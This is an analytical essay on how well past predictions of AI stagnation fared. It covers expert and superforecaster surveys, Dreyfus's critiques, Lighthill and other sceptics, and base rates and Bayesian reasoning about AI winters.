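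AI has always had schools built around one big idea, such as logic, neural networks or scale. Marcus saw evidence for hybrid systems even in Claude Code, and Minsky was still defending his guess about larger networks two decades after he made it. Sutskever showed less attachment to a single idea when he said that pretraining, the approach that had made him famous, had reached a plateau.

Tetlock did not study AI researchers, and it is too easy to call someone a hedgehog after their forecast fails. Still, his finding suggests caution about famous stall predictions, because people with one big idea tend to make bold, memorable claims, and readers remember the few that come true.

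### Have specialists underrated recent progress?

Surveys since 2016 allow a more direct test because many of their questions now have answers. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades two surveys in which the researcher Katja Grace questioned people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. By mid-2023, they had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others.

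When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the researchers were too pessimistic about all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023. Some had already been reached before the survey, such as beating top poker players, which an AI program did in 2019 but the median respondent expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

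Alexander suspects that many researchers gave a number of years that sounded reasonable, whatever the state of the technology. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical expected date moved back by three years. If he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck.

Philip Tetlock's later work popularised the term *superforecasters* for people with unusually good forecasting records, mostly on world events. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and also included questions on AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

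| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are

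superforecasters: (0.907² + 0.928² + 0.799² + 0.977²) / 4 ≈ 0.82

subject experts: (0.786² + 0.750² + 0.565² + 0.914²) / 4 ≈ 0.58

Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 percent every time. But the institute highlighted these results because they were surprising, and all four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four.

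The specialists were less wrong about AI, but perhaps not because they understood it better. They did worse than the superforecasters on the same tournament's questions about climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and subject experts $3.50. Specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own field, which would explain why they were closer on AI and further off on hydrogen.

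Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Anyone who predicts a stall is disagreeing with that formula, and being a specialist did not help people beat it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs monthly surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some of the forecasts proved too low almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

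In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's future impact by about twice as much as the experts had, and by then they expected slightly faster progress than the experts did.

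Superforecasters underestimated even how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In February 2026, their median date for AI to beat them on a test called ForecastBench was 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had likely drawn level by mid-July.

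A group in which many people expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts from 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They overestimated scores on one programming test and underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so long-term views were of little use in predicting who would be accurate over one year.

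Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third out of the 421. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 24 hours, up from about five hours. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, although the measurement was very uncertain. She had joined METR, which produces these measurements.

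A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to automate its own development, included dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. By November even this group was surprised by how much AI was speeding up AI research, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their predicted dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

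Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranked the groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a great open problem in mathematics until about 2054. But AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd expects rapid progress and chose which forecasts to compare, but the evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute points the same way. He adds that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects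 on employment or economic output.

### Did most researchers predict a wall in 2025?

Sceptics have often relied on a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with confident forecasts by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

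AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76 percent figure may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 answers.

The survey is poor evidence that most researchers expected a stall. Respondents made an undated claim about particular methods and did not say that AI would stop improving. A person can consistently believe that current methods will improve for years and still fall short of AGI. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covered, since reasoning models had only just appeared. If the phrase meant larger pretraining runs, developers soon showed by their actions that they agreed, but if it meant neural networks in general, the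 claim is still open.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders benefit from optimistic forecasts. Fortune noted that forecasts of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers regard these forecasts as marketing. Car executives had the same incentive and missed nearly all their dates for robotaxis, but the forecasts by AI leaders in Todd's comparison were only a little too early. A forecaster's incentive therefore helps a reader guess the direction of an error but not its size.

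Academics have reasons to be cautious. AAAI says that after several AI winters, researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". It also notes that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from building them. A professor who doubts that scale is enough is therefore also defending the kind of research a university can afford. Researchers who work on symbolic techniques have a similar interest. In the AAAI survey, 62 percent of those who answered thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and these researchers would benefit if funders agreed.

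Funders can have an interest in predicting either progress or stagnation. A programme manager, such as DARPA's representative at the 1984 panel, has a budget that depends on the field doing well. Lighthill was an outsider to AI but hardly neutral, since he wrote for a funder that wanted to make a cut. Independent critics have incentives too, especially if subscribers pay them to be sceptical. Good Judgment, which complained that the February forecasts about ForecastBench were less "bullish" than the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested, also has a commercial interest because it sells the services of superforecasters.

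A simple calculation shows why a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. Suppose a reader thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. A company leader would publicly deny that one was coming 95 percent of the time if progress were about to continue, and 80 percent of the time if it were about to slow. After hearing a denial, the reader should put the chance of continued progress at

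0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

which is hardly any change. But if the leader admits that a slowdown is coming, its chance becomes

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80 percent

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a lifelong critic who concedes that a new system works well.

### Position or type of claim?

Several people who predicted stalls were right about one thing and wrong about another, so their records offer a way to test whether being an AI researcher or an outsider explains the difference.

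| Forecaster | Position | Largely right about | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill | Outsider chosen by a funder | General-purpose search | Machines reading handwriting |
| Bar-Hillel | Translation researcher | The translation programs of his day | Good automatic translation ever |
| Minsky and Papert | Rivals of the neural network school | Simple perceptrons | Networks with many layers |
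| Marcus | Cognitive scientist and critic | The need for more than pure scaling | Larger models nearing their limit in 2022 |
| Brooks | Roboticist | How slowly robotaxis would spread | An AI winter soon after January 2024 |

Despite their very different backgrounds, each of them did well when discussing a method or product whose weaknesses they could describe, and badly when predicting what other methods or later versions could do. Five well-known examples cannot rule out a small advantage for insiders, but it seems to matter less than the type of claim.

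AI researchers can probably identify the right obstacle more easily than outsiders can. But an outsider can learn about it from them, as Lighthill did, and readers can check a published argument without knowing the author's job.

Private information is harder for outsiders to replace. Licklider got his from ARPA's director, and OpenAI's employees knew about Orion's disappointing results before outsiders did. This gave the employees an advantage in predicting the next few months, but they could not tell from those results how soon another method would make up for them.

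## Which predictions were right for the wrong reasons?

Anyone who bet against AI in 1961 because of Mortimer Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem would have been right for decades, but the theorem had nothing to do with AI's slow progress.

A correct prediction is weak evidence for the argument behind it if the event was likely anyway. Suppose a reader thinks an argument for a stall is as likely to be sound as not. If it is sound, the chance of a stall is 90 percent. If it is unsound, the chance might still be 60 percent, because ambitious research often disappoints. After a stall, the chance that the argument was sound is

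(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 percent

which is only a little higher than before. If an unsound argument had left just a 10 percent chance of a stall, the answer would be 90 percent.

A reader can learn more from two tests than from the outcome alone. The *cause test* is whether the stall would have happened without the cause the forecaster named. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking forecasting models in a similar way, by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. The *route test*, which can be applied only after somebody overcomes the obstacle, is whether they did so in the way the critic had called necessary.

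Hubert Dreyfus is a good case for these tests because he explained his reasons at length and much of what he expected happened. Armstrong and colleagues called his work "very prescient", and Muehlhauser largely agreed, but the tests give a more mixed result.

### What Dreyfus argued

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began with a list of disappointments. Early success in games, problem solving and translation had led to bold claims and then to unexpected trouble. For example, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not.

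Dreyfus blamed AI's stagnation on the way digital computers handle information, because he thought people relied on three abilities that these machines lacked. People are dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, so a chess player can notice an undefended rook without checking every piece. They can tell what is essential to a problem before they start solving it. They also tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a scientist at Los Alamos, and people interpret the phrase only as precisely as they need to.

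He argued that ambiguity would trap a computer in a circle. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. People can leave all these meanings a little vague, but he thought a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any of them, because "the digital computer by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance". He believed significant progress on language would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain. He was less sure how soon progress would stop, writing that the boundary "may be near" and, twenty pages later, that it "is near".

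In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that people do not build up a scene from neutral facts, because their bodies, needs and purposes determine what they notice. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, since the taste depends partly on what they expected. He therefore thought a machine that could use natural language would need a body to be "at home in the world". He concluded that further significant progress in AI was "extremely unlikely".

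Twenty years later, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) put more emphasis on tacit skill. Dreyfus's brother Stuart had described how beginners at chess follow rules, while experts see what to do. Edward Feigenbaum argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this was like claiming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

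### The chess game

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He later protested that this was a correct report on the programs of the time and not a forecast. CASTAC, a blog by anthropologists who study technology, repeats a popular story in which he instead said that a computer could not beat even a child at chess, and then lost to a computer himself.

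Dreyfus played Richard Greenblatt's chess program, MacHack, at MIT in 1967. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, Dreyfus found a move that threatened the computer's queen. MacHack kept checking his king until it could force an exchange of queens, and eventually checkmated him in the middle of the board. One game against a man who called himself "a rank amateur" is little evidence of the program's strength, but MacHack also beat a player rated 1510 in a Boston tournament that spring, which is better evidence.

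Dreyfus's defence covers only the sentence people usually quote. In 1965 he also argued that a program must prune its search to finish in time, and will sometimes discard the winning line. He granted that a computer could in principle work through all of chess, but still concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". After losing to MacHack, he wrote that the program seemed to have stopped improving, which was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers.

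This argument fails the cause test. Deep Blue won by doing more of the step-by-step calculation that Dreyfus had thought inadequate, so the main limit on earlier programs had been slow computers. The argument also fails the route test, because AlphaZero, whose neural network gave it something like the ability Dreyfus described, still ran on digital chips.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a digital computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since learned to play it. In a passage that Daily Papert reprints, Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. The accusation was fair for both chess and ping-pong.

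### How computers learned to handle ambiguity

Dreyfus's argument about context was better, because the programs of his day did fail where they needed context. In 1972 he applied the argument to speech, writing that further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect.

Engineers dealt with this by giving the computer expectations. For a recording A, a typical speech recogniser of the 1990s looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

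P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. "Pear" and "pair" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them. The second can, because "the pear is ripe" is a much more likely sentence than "the pair is ripe". The program avoids the circularity because it compares whole sequences and never has to choose one word before the others.

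Language models do this more thoroughly. They represent each word as a long list of numbers that at first covers all the word's meanings. Each layer of the network then adjusts the lists based on the surrounding words, so the meanings become clearer together.

A digital computer stores only discrete values, but it can use them to represent uncertainty. It can store a 60 percent chance of one meaning and a 40 percent chance of another, and act on both. Dreyfus seems to have assumed that a machine whose own state is always definite can represent only definite things. This was probably his most important mistake, because his case for "computers of an entirely different sort" depended on it.

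### Did neural networks prove him right?

Dreyfus and his defenders reasonably reply that his target was symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules, and that neural networks support his view because they learn from examples instead. In 1992 he called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme and wrote that his position had "predicted and explained" its decline.

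Much of what he wrote earlier supports this. In 1965 he attacked the assumption that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. In 1972 he wrote that people learn informal activities, such as understanding language in context, by generalising from examples. He also conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including a brain, and today's neural networks are digital simulations of something loosely like a brain.

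In 1992 he also pointed out that a symbolic program takes longer to find what it needs as its store of facts grows, while people find relevant facts more easily when they know more about a subject. He inferred that people must store knowledge in some other way. Neural networks do store it differently, and a language model of a given size does about the same amount of calculation for each word however much text it was trained on.

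But the reply makes Dreyfus's earlier position sound more accurate than it was. He had said that simulating the brain was impossible in practice, and that "nothing" could be done directly towards building intelligent machines with the computers of the time. He could have considered neural networks then, since his 1972 book mentions a "brash" prediction about mechanical secretaries by Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network. When neural networks became popular again, Dreyfus welcomed them but wondered whether their successes would generalise.

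He also described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. At one stage he and his brother suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, an idea he later called vague and implausible. His conclusion stayed the same while his arguments for it changed, so the failure of symbolic AI cannot show that all of them were right.

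Neural networks do not support Dreyfus's claim about the body either. In a television programme contrasting his views with those of Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, his critics cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills, and a body that other people could move around. He thought bodily skills and imagination might be necessary for learning common sense even from books.

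Language models have since provided a cleaner test, because they have no body. One of Lenat's examples of a hard sentence was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Dreyfus thought that readers understand this by imagining how they would feel in Mary's place. Current models correctly take "it" to mean the dog, or the window if the second sentence instead has Mary press her nose up against it. In Dreyfus's defense, the models' common sense comes from writers who had bodies, but he had said that the machine itself would need one.

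| Claim | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit facts and rules will not produce common sense | Cyc never achieved it | Right so far |
| Informal skills come from examples, not rules | Programs that learn from examples overtook rule-based ones in translation and speech | Largely right |
| Digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity | Speech recognisers and language models do | Wrong |
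| Chess programs will always lose some games that people can win | The best programs now beat every human player | Wrong |
| Using language requires a body | Language models have none | Wrong for written language |
| A chess player with a computer's help would be formidable | Such teams could beat the best programs for some years after Deep Blue | Right |

His broader prediction that AI would stall only partly passes the cause test. Computers in the late 1960s were so slow that researchers would have struggled even if they had accepted his diagnosis and given up rules. Neural network research, which did not depend on rules, stalled at about the same time. But even after computers became thousands of times faster, nobody managed to write down common sense as rules, so the reliance on rules was also an obstacle.

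Hubert Dreyfus was right that AI would succeed through something other than explicit rules, but wrong that it would need a different kind of computer or a body. A funder who believed him in 1972 would have been wise to avoid Cyc, but might also have rejected every neural network that ran on a digital machine.

### Bar-Hillel, Lighthill and the robotaxi sceptics

Bar-Hillel does better on the tests than Dreyfus, who quoted Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen at length. Bar-Hillel said that consistently good translation would require machines that learn, which is how it was eventually achieved. But missing world knowledge was only one of the problems with early translation programs. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, reported that programs found far more grammatical readings of ordinary sentences than anyone had expected. Translations would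 therefore have been poor even if a program had known that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

Whether Lighthill was right for the right reason depends on whether he is judged on the British funding cuts or on the failure of general-purpose search. The cuts would probably have happened even without the combinatorial explosion, because the research council already wanted grounds for them. General-purpose search did fail because of the combinatorial explosion, as he argued. The expert systems that followed relied on knowledge supplied by people, as he expected, but the programs that later mastered speech and Go learned most of what they needed.

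Among the sceptics about self-driving cars, Cringely was most clearly right for the wrong reason. He cited liability, but the cars would not have been ready in 2019 even without that problem. The sceptics who pointed to rare situations had a better reason, since Waymo's cars still need human advice in those situations. Brooks was right about the pace of progress but wrongly expected it to begin with fixed stops.

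### Sound reasons, wrong forecasts

Dreyfus's remarks on dictation show the reverse problem. He correctly identified what speech recognition lacked, but the lack did not stop progress, and engineers learned from it what to add.

Sceptics made a similar mistake when they took the pretraining slowdown of late 2024 as evidence that AI as a whole had stalled. Their evidence was reasonable, and developers took the problem seriously enough to put more effort into reasoning models, but a slowdown in one method did not end progress. Piekniewski's doubts about self-driving cars were well founded, but they were an equally poor guide to AI as a whole.

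Forecasters whose predictions fail can always claim that their reasoning was sound. Readers can check this by looking at how people solved the problem. The forecaster's reason was probably a good one if they had to deal with the obstacle the forecaster named, as the speech engineers did, but not if they never had to deal with it, as with Gödel's theorem.

### How much credit should each kind earn?

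In 1992 Dreyfus assessed both Cyc and neural networks, which helps show how far his earlier success carried over. Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success, while Dreyfus was convinced it was "doomed". If "doomed" meant a 5 percent chance, Cyc's failure gives Lenat a Brier score of 0.36 and Dreyfus a better score of 0.0025. Cyc relied on explicit facts and rules, the approach Dreyfus had criticised since 1965, so readers had good reason to trust him about it. His doubts about neural networks deserved much less weight, because he had been right about rules and neural networks did not depend on them.

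Forecasters who get both the outcome and the reason right deserve a lot of trust on the same method, and rather less on a new one. If they get only the outcome right, they deserve no more credit than someone who predicted the same stall without giving a reason. They may still deserve some credit if few people expected a stall, but their argument should not persuade anyone next time.

A forecaster who reasons well but predicts wrongly can be more useful than one who was lucky. An engineer in 1972 could have learned more about speech recognition from Dreyfus than from an optimist who correctly expected dictation machines but had no idea what they would need. But the engineer should have ignored Dreyfus's view that further progress was unlikely. A forecaster who diagnoses problems well is worth listening to about what the next obstacle is, but should be trusted on how long it will last only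 if they also have a record of judging how soon other people find a way around such obstacles.

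## How often have predictions of stagnation come true?

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often predictions of AI stagnation come true. Existing collections of forecasts cover other topics. Wang and Potter looked for forecasts of when AI would arrive, and the State of AI Report grades its own forecasts on topics as varied as image recognition and Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 percent came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that the collection consisted mostly of forecasts that were easy for the searchers to find. Anyone who collects predictions of stagnation will have the same problem.

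### A warning every year

A rough base rate doesn't require a collection. Imagine someone who announced every year from 1956 to 2025 that AI would slump within five years. If AI slumped in 1974 and again in 1987, the warnings from 1969 to 1973 and from 1982 to 1986 were right. That makes 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. If only the 1987 slump counts, 5 out of 70 were right, or 7 percent. (Warnings from 2022 onwards could still come true, but leaving them out changes each figure by less than one percentage point.)

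There is good support for counting either one or two general slumps in AI. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A brief history of AI* that AI had "essentially fallen apart twice". Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, doubts that there was a general slump in the 1970s, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Including the slumps in particular methods, such as machine translation and neural networks, gives a higher count. How often predictions of stagnation came true depends as much on how far ahead they extended as on how many slumps are counted.

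| Slumps counted | Right within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 only | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 1974 and 1987 | 3% | 14% | 29% |
| 1966, 1969, 1974 and 1987 | 6% | 26% | 40% |

The imaginary forecaster's success rate can therefore range from 1 to 40 percent, even though they know nothing about AI in any of these cases.

A definition based on investment could lower the rate further. In *The prospect of an AI winter*, published in March 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide AI investment. He gave this a 5 percent chance by 2030. A smaller fall would not count, however much interest in AI declined.

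Two events are also too few for a good estimate. If slumps occur at random at a constant average rate, two in 70 years gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 40 percent for the chance of a slump in any five-year period. The rate may also have changed. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic and government-funded, and today's AI as mostly commercial and investor-funded. Investors may panic more easily than research agencies, but AI companies now have far more paying customers, so it is hard to tell whether the old rate is too low or too high for today.

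### Twenty-one predictions

Counting actual predictions gives a different answer, because people don't issue warnings at regular intervals. Mortimer Taube made some of the earliest predictions. Besides his argument from Gödel's theorem, his 1961 book argued that translation takes intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading after four chapters, found little support for the claim that computers cannot have intuition.

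Warnings became more common during the expert-system boom. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune he was worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later the Fortune writer who had quoted him predicted that expert systems that could routinely outperform human experts would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". Muehlhauser quotes both articles.

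James Hendler, a computer scientist who had managed research at DARPA, asked in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) whether the field was heading for another slump. His answer was "Not if we take action now." Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the three conditions that Hendler blamed for the slump of the 1980s:

- The US government had cut research funding in the 1970s, and the effect came five to ten years later, once approved projects had run their course.
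- AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which were successful in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress.
- The hardware for AI had quickly become much cheaper, which upset the balance of power within research.

According to an archived version of Wikipedia's *AI winter*, Hendler saw American and European funders again moving money from basic research to applications, and warned of a winter in the 2010s.

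Deep learning boomed in the 2010s instead. Cheap hardware, which Hendler had listed among the causes of the last slump, helped start the boom because researchers could train neural networks on graphics chips made for video games. His argument about the delayed effect of funding cuts was doubtful even for the 1980s. The archived Wikipedia article dates DARPA's cutbacks to 1973 and 1974, so by his reasoning they should have hurt most between about 1978 and 1984, but expert systems were attracting heavy investment by the early 1980s.

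Journalists took up the subject a decade later. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that scientists were worried about the troubles of self-driving cars. In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an ‘AI winter’?* quoted Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University on "a general feeling of plateau". Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn", while Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought that AI was still in its "wonder years". OpenAI published GPT-3 that May. In September 2021 Fortune's *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) reported that the slump had not come, although self-driving cars were still being tested in only a few cities.

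The table below combines these cases with better-known ones. Each row is a public prediction that AI, or one of its methods or products, would stall, lose support or fall short of a goal. Each prediction was made by a named person or publication in a known year. Repeated predictions by the same forecaster about the same subject count once.

This rule leaves out several texts that people might cite as warnings. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) only asked "are we looking at a new AI Winter?", a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. In 1984 Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter but called it unlikely. In *Another AI winter* (2019), Peter McCluskey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would clearly decline over about five years, a 40 percent chance that it clearly would not, and a 50 percent chance that the outcome would be ambiguous. The Popular Science article relied partly on Piekniewski,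 who is listed separately. William Eden's forecast of a winter, which Grunewald was answering, is too recent to grade.

On the strict reading, a prediction counts as correct only if the forecaster's strongest wording came true. If the forecaster predicted a slump without giving a date, it must have arrived within five years, and a claim that something cannot be done must still hold. On the lenient reading, it is enough that a milder wording came true or a smaller slump occurred, and a claim that something cannot be done need only have held for ten years.

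| Forecaster | Claim | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Good automatic translation is unattainable | False alarm | Hit |
| Taube, 1961 | Translation takes intuition that computers cannot have | False alarm | Hit |
| Shannon, 1963 | Nothing spectacular from imitating neurons for a decade or two | Hit | Hit |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | AI on digital computers is near its limit | False alarm | Partial |
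| ALPAC, 1966 | No machine translation of general scientific text soon | Partial | Hit |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Networks with many layers will prove sterile | False alarm | Hit |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No highly general learning system in the twentieth century | Hit | Hit |
| Winston, 1982 | The AI fad will end in great disappointment | Hit | Hit |
| McCarthy, 1984 | Expert systems will stay brittle without common sense | Hit | Hit |
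| Fortune, 1984 | Expert systems will rarely outperform experts | Hit | Hit |
| Schank, 1984 | Disappointed companies will bring on a winter | Partial | Hit |
| Ohlander, 1984 | A shakeout among AI companies | Hit | Hit |
| INPUT, 1985 | Buyers will go from overrating expert systems to undervaluing them | Partial | Hit |
| Hendler, 2008 | A winter in the 2010s unless people act | False alarm | Cannot grade |
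| Brooks, 2018 | Robotaxis will spread slowly | Partial | Hit |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | An AI winter is almost certain | False alarm | Partial |
| Cringely, 2019 | No self-driving cars this year | Hit | Hit |
| Sharkey, 2020 | An "AI autumn" | False alarm | False alarm |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | False alarm | Partial |
| Brooks, 2024 | A winter may be just around the corner | False alarm | False alarm |
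| Sutskever, 2024 | Pretraining as we know it will end | Cannot grade | Partial |

On the strict reading, 7 of the 20 claims that can be graded are hits (35 percent), 4 are partial hits and 9 are false alarms. On the lenient reading, 14 of 20 are hits (70 percent), 4 are partial hits and 2 are false alarms.

These predictions were chosen as illustrations rather than sampled, so neither percentage estimates how often such predictions generally come true. Many of the grades are also debatable. Lighthill's claim about general systems counts as a hit here, but his claim that machines reading handwriting was out of reach would count as a strict false alarm. Cringely's safe one-year forecast gets the same credit as Shannon's, which covered two decades.

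Seven of the listed predictions are of a slump or standstill in AI as a whole: those by Dreyfus, Winston, Schank, Hendler, Piekniewski, Sharkey and Brooks (in 2024). On the strict reading, Winston's is the only hit and Schank's is the only partial hit. They made these predictions in 1982 and 1984, when the imaginary forecaster who predicts a slump every year would also have been right.

### Which predictions people remember

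The table probably makes stall predictions look more accurate than they were, because successful predictions are easier to find. Suppose 14 of 100 predictions came true. If readers remember half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, they will remember 7 successes and about 4 failures, and will think that more than 60 percent of the predictions came true.

Far more people remember McDermott's successful warning than the false reassurances of the period. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, quoted his worst case in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and noted that a winter set in about five years later. One of the false reassurances came in 1988 from Raj Reddy, then president of the main American AI association, who told its members that "the mythical AI winter may have turned into an AI spring", according to the archived Wikipedia article.

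People can also remember something as a prediction when it wasn't one. McCluskey at first reported that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted a 20 percent fall in DeepMind's staff within a year. Hanson replied that conference organisers had asked speakers for a topic the audience could make forecasts about, and that he had only suggested this one. Without his correction, a later count of predictions might have wrongly attributed a false alarm to him.

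The predictions are not independent either. Four of the seven strict hits, those of Winston, McCarthy, Fortune and Ohlander, concern the same expert-systems boom, so they are closer to one success than to four. False alarms also cluster. Piekniewski's 2018 post drew nearly a quarter of a million views, and he wrote in his follow-up, *AI winter – update*, that Bloomberg, Forbes, the BBC and others had picked it up. This popularity was evidence that many people had read his argument, not that many had reached the same conclusion separately, but he took it as almost a proof "that something is going on behind the scenes".

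Repeated warnings of stagnation are common elsewhere in computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Grunewald quotes Peter Lee's 2016 joke that the number of people predicting the law's death also doubles every two years.

Finally, a warning may prevent the slump it predicts. McDermott opened the 1984 panel by saying that researchers should discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent a winter, and Hendler's warning applied only if nobody acted. If people had listened and avoided a slump, a sound warning would now look like a false alarm. This probably isn't what happened after 2008, because the boom came from better results with neural networks, not from more modest promises. Wilson still suggests that researchers counter hype by reminding the public of older successes in language processing, such as spam filters.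 A warning can also help cause a slump, as Lighthill's report did in Britain.

### Combining the base rate with an argument

A low base rate doesn't make a good argument worthless. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two:

odds after = odds before × L

The likelihood ratio, L, is the chance that someone would publish such an argument if a slump were coming, divided by the chance that someone would publish it if no slump were coming.

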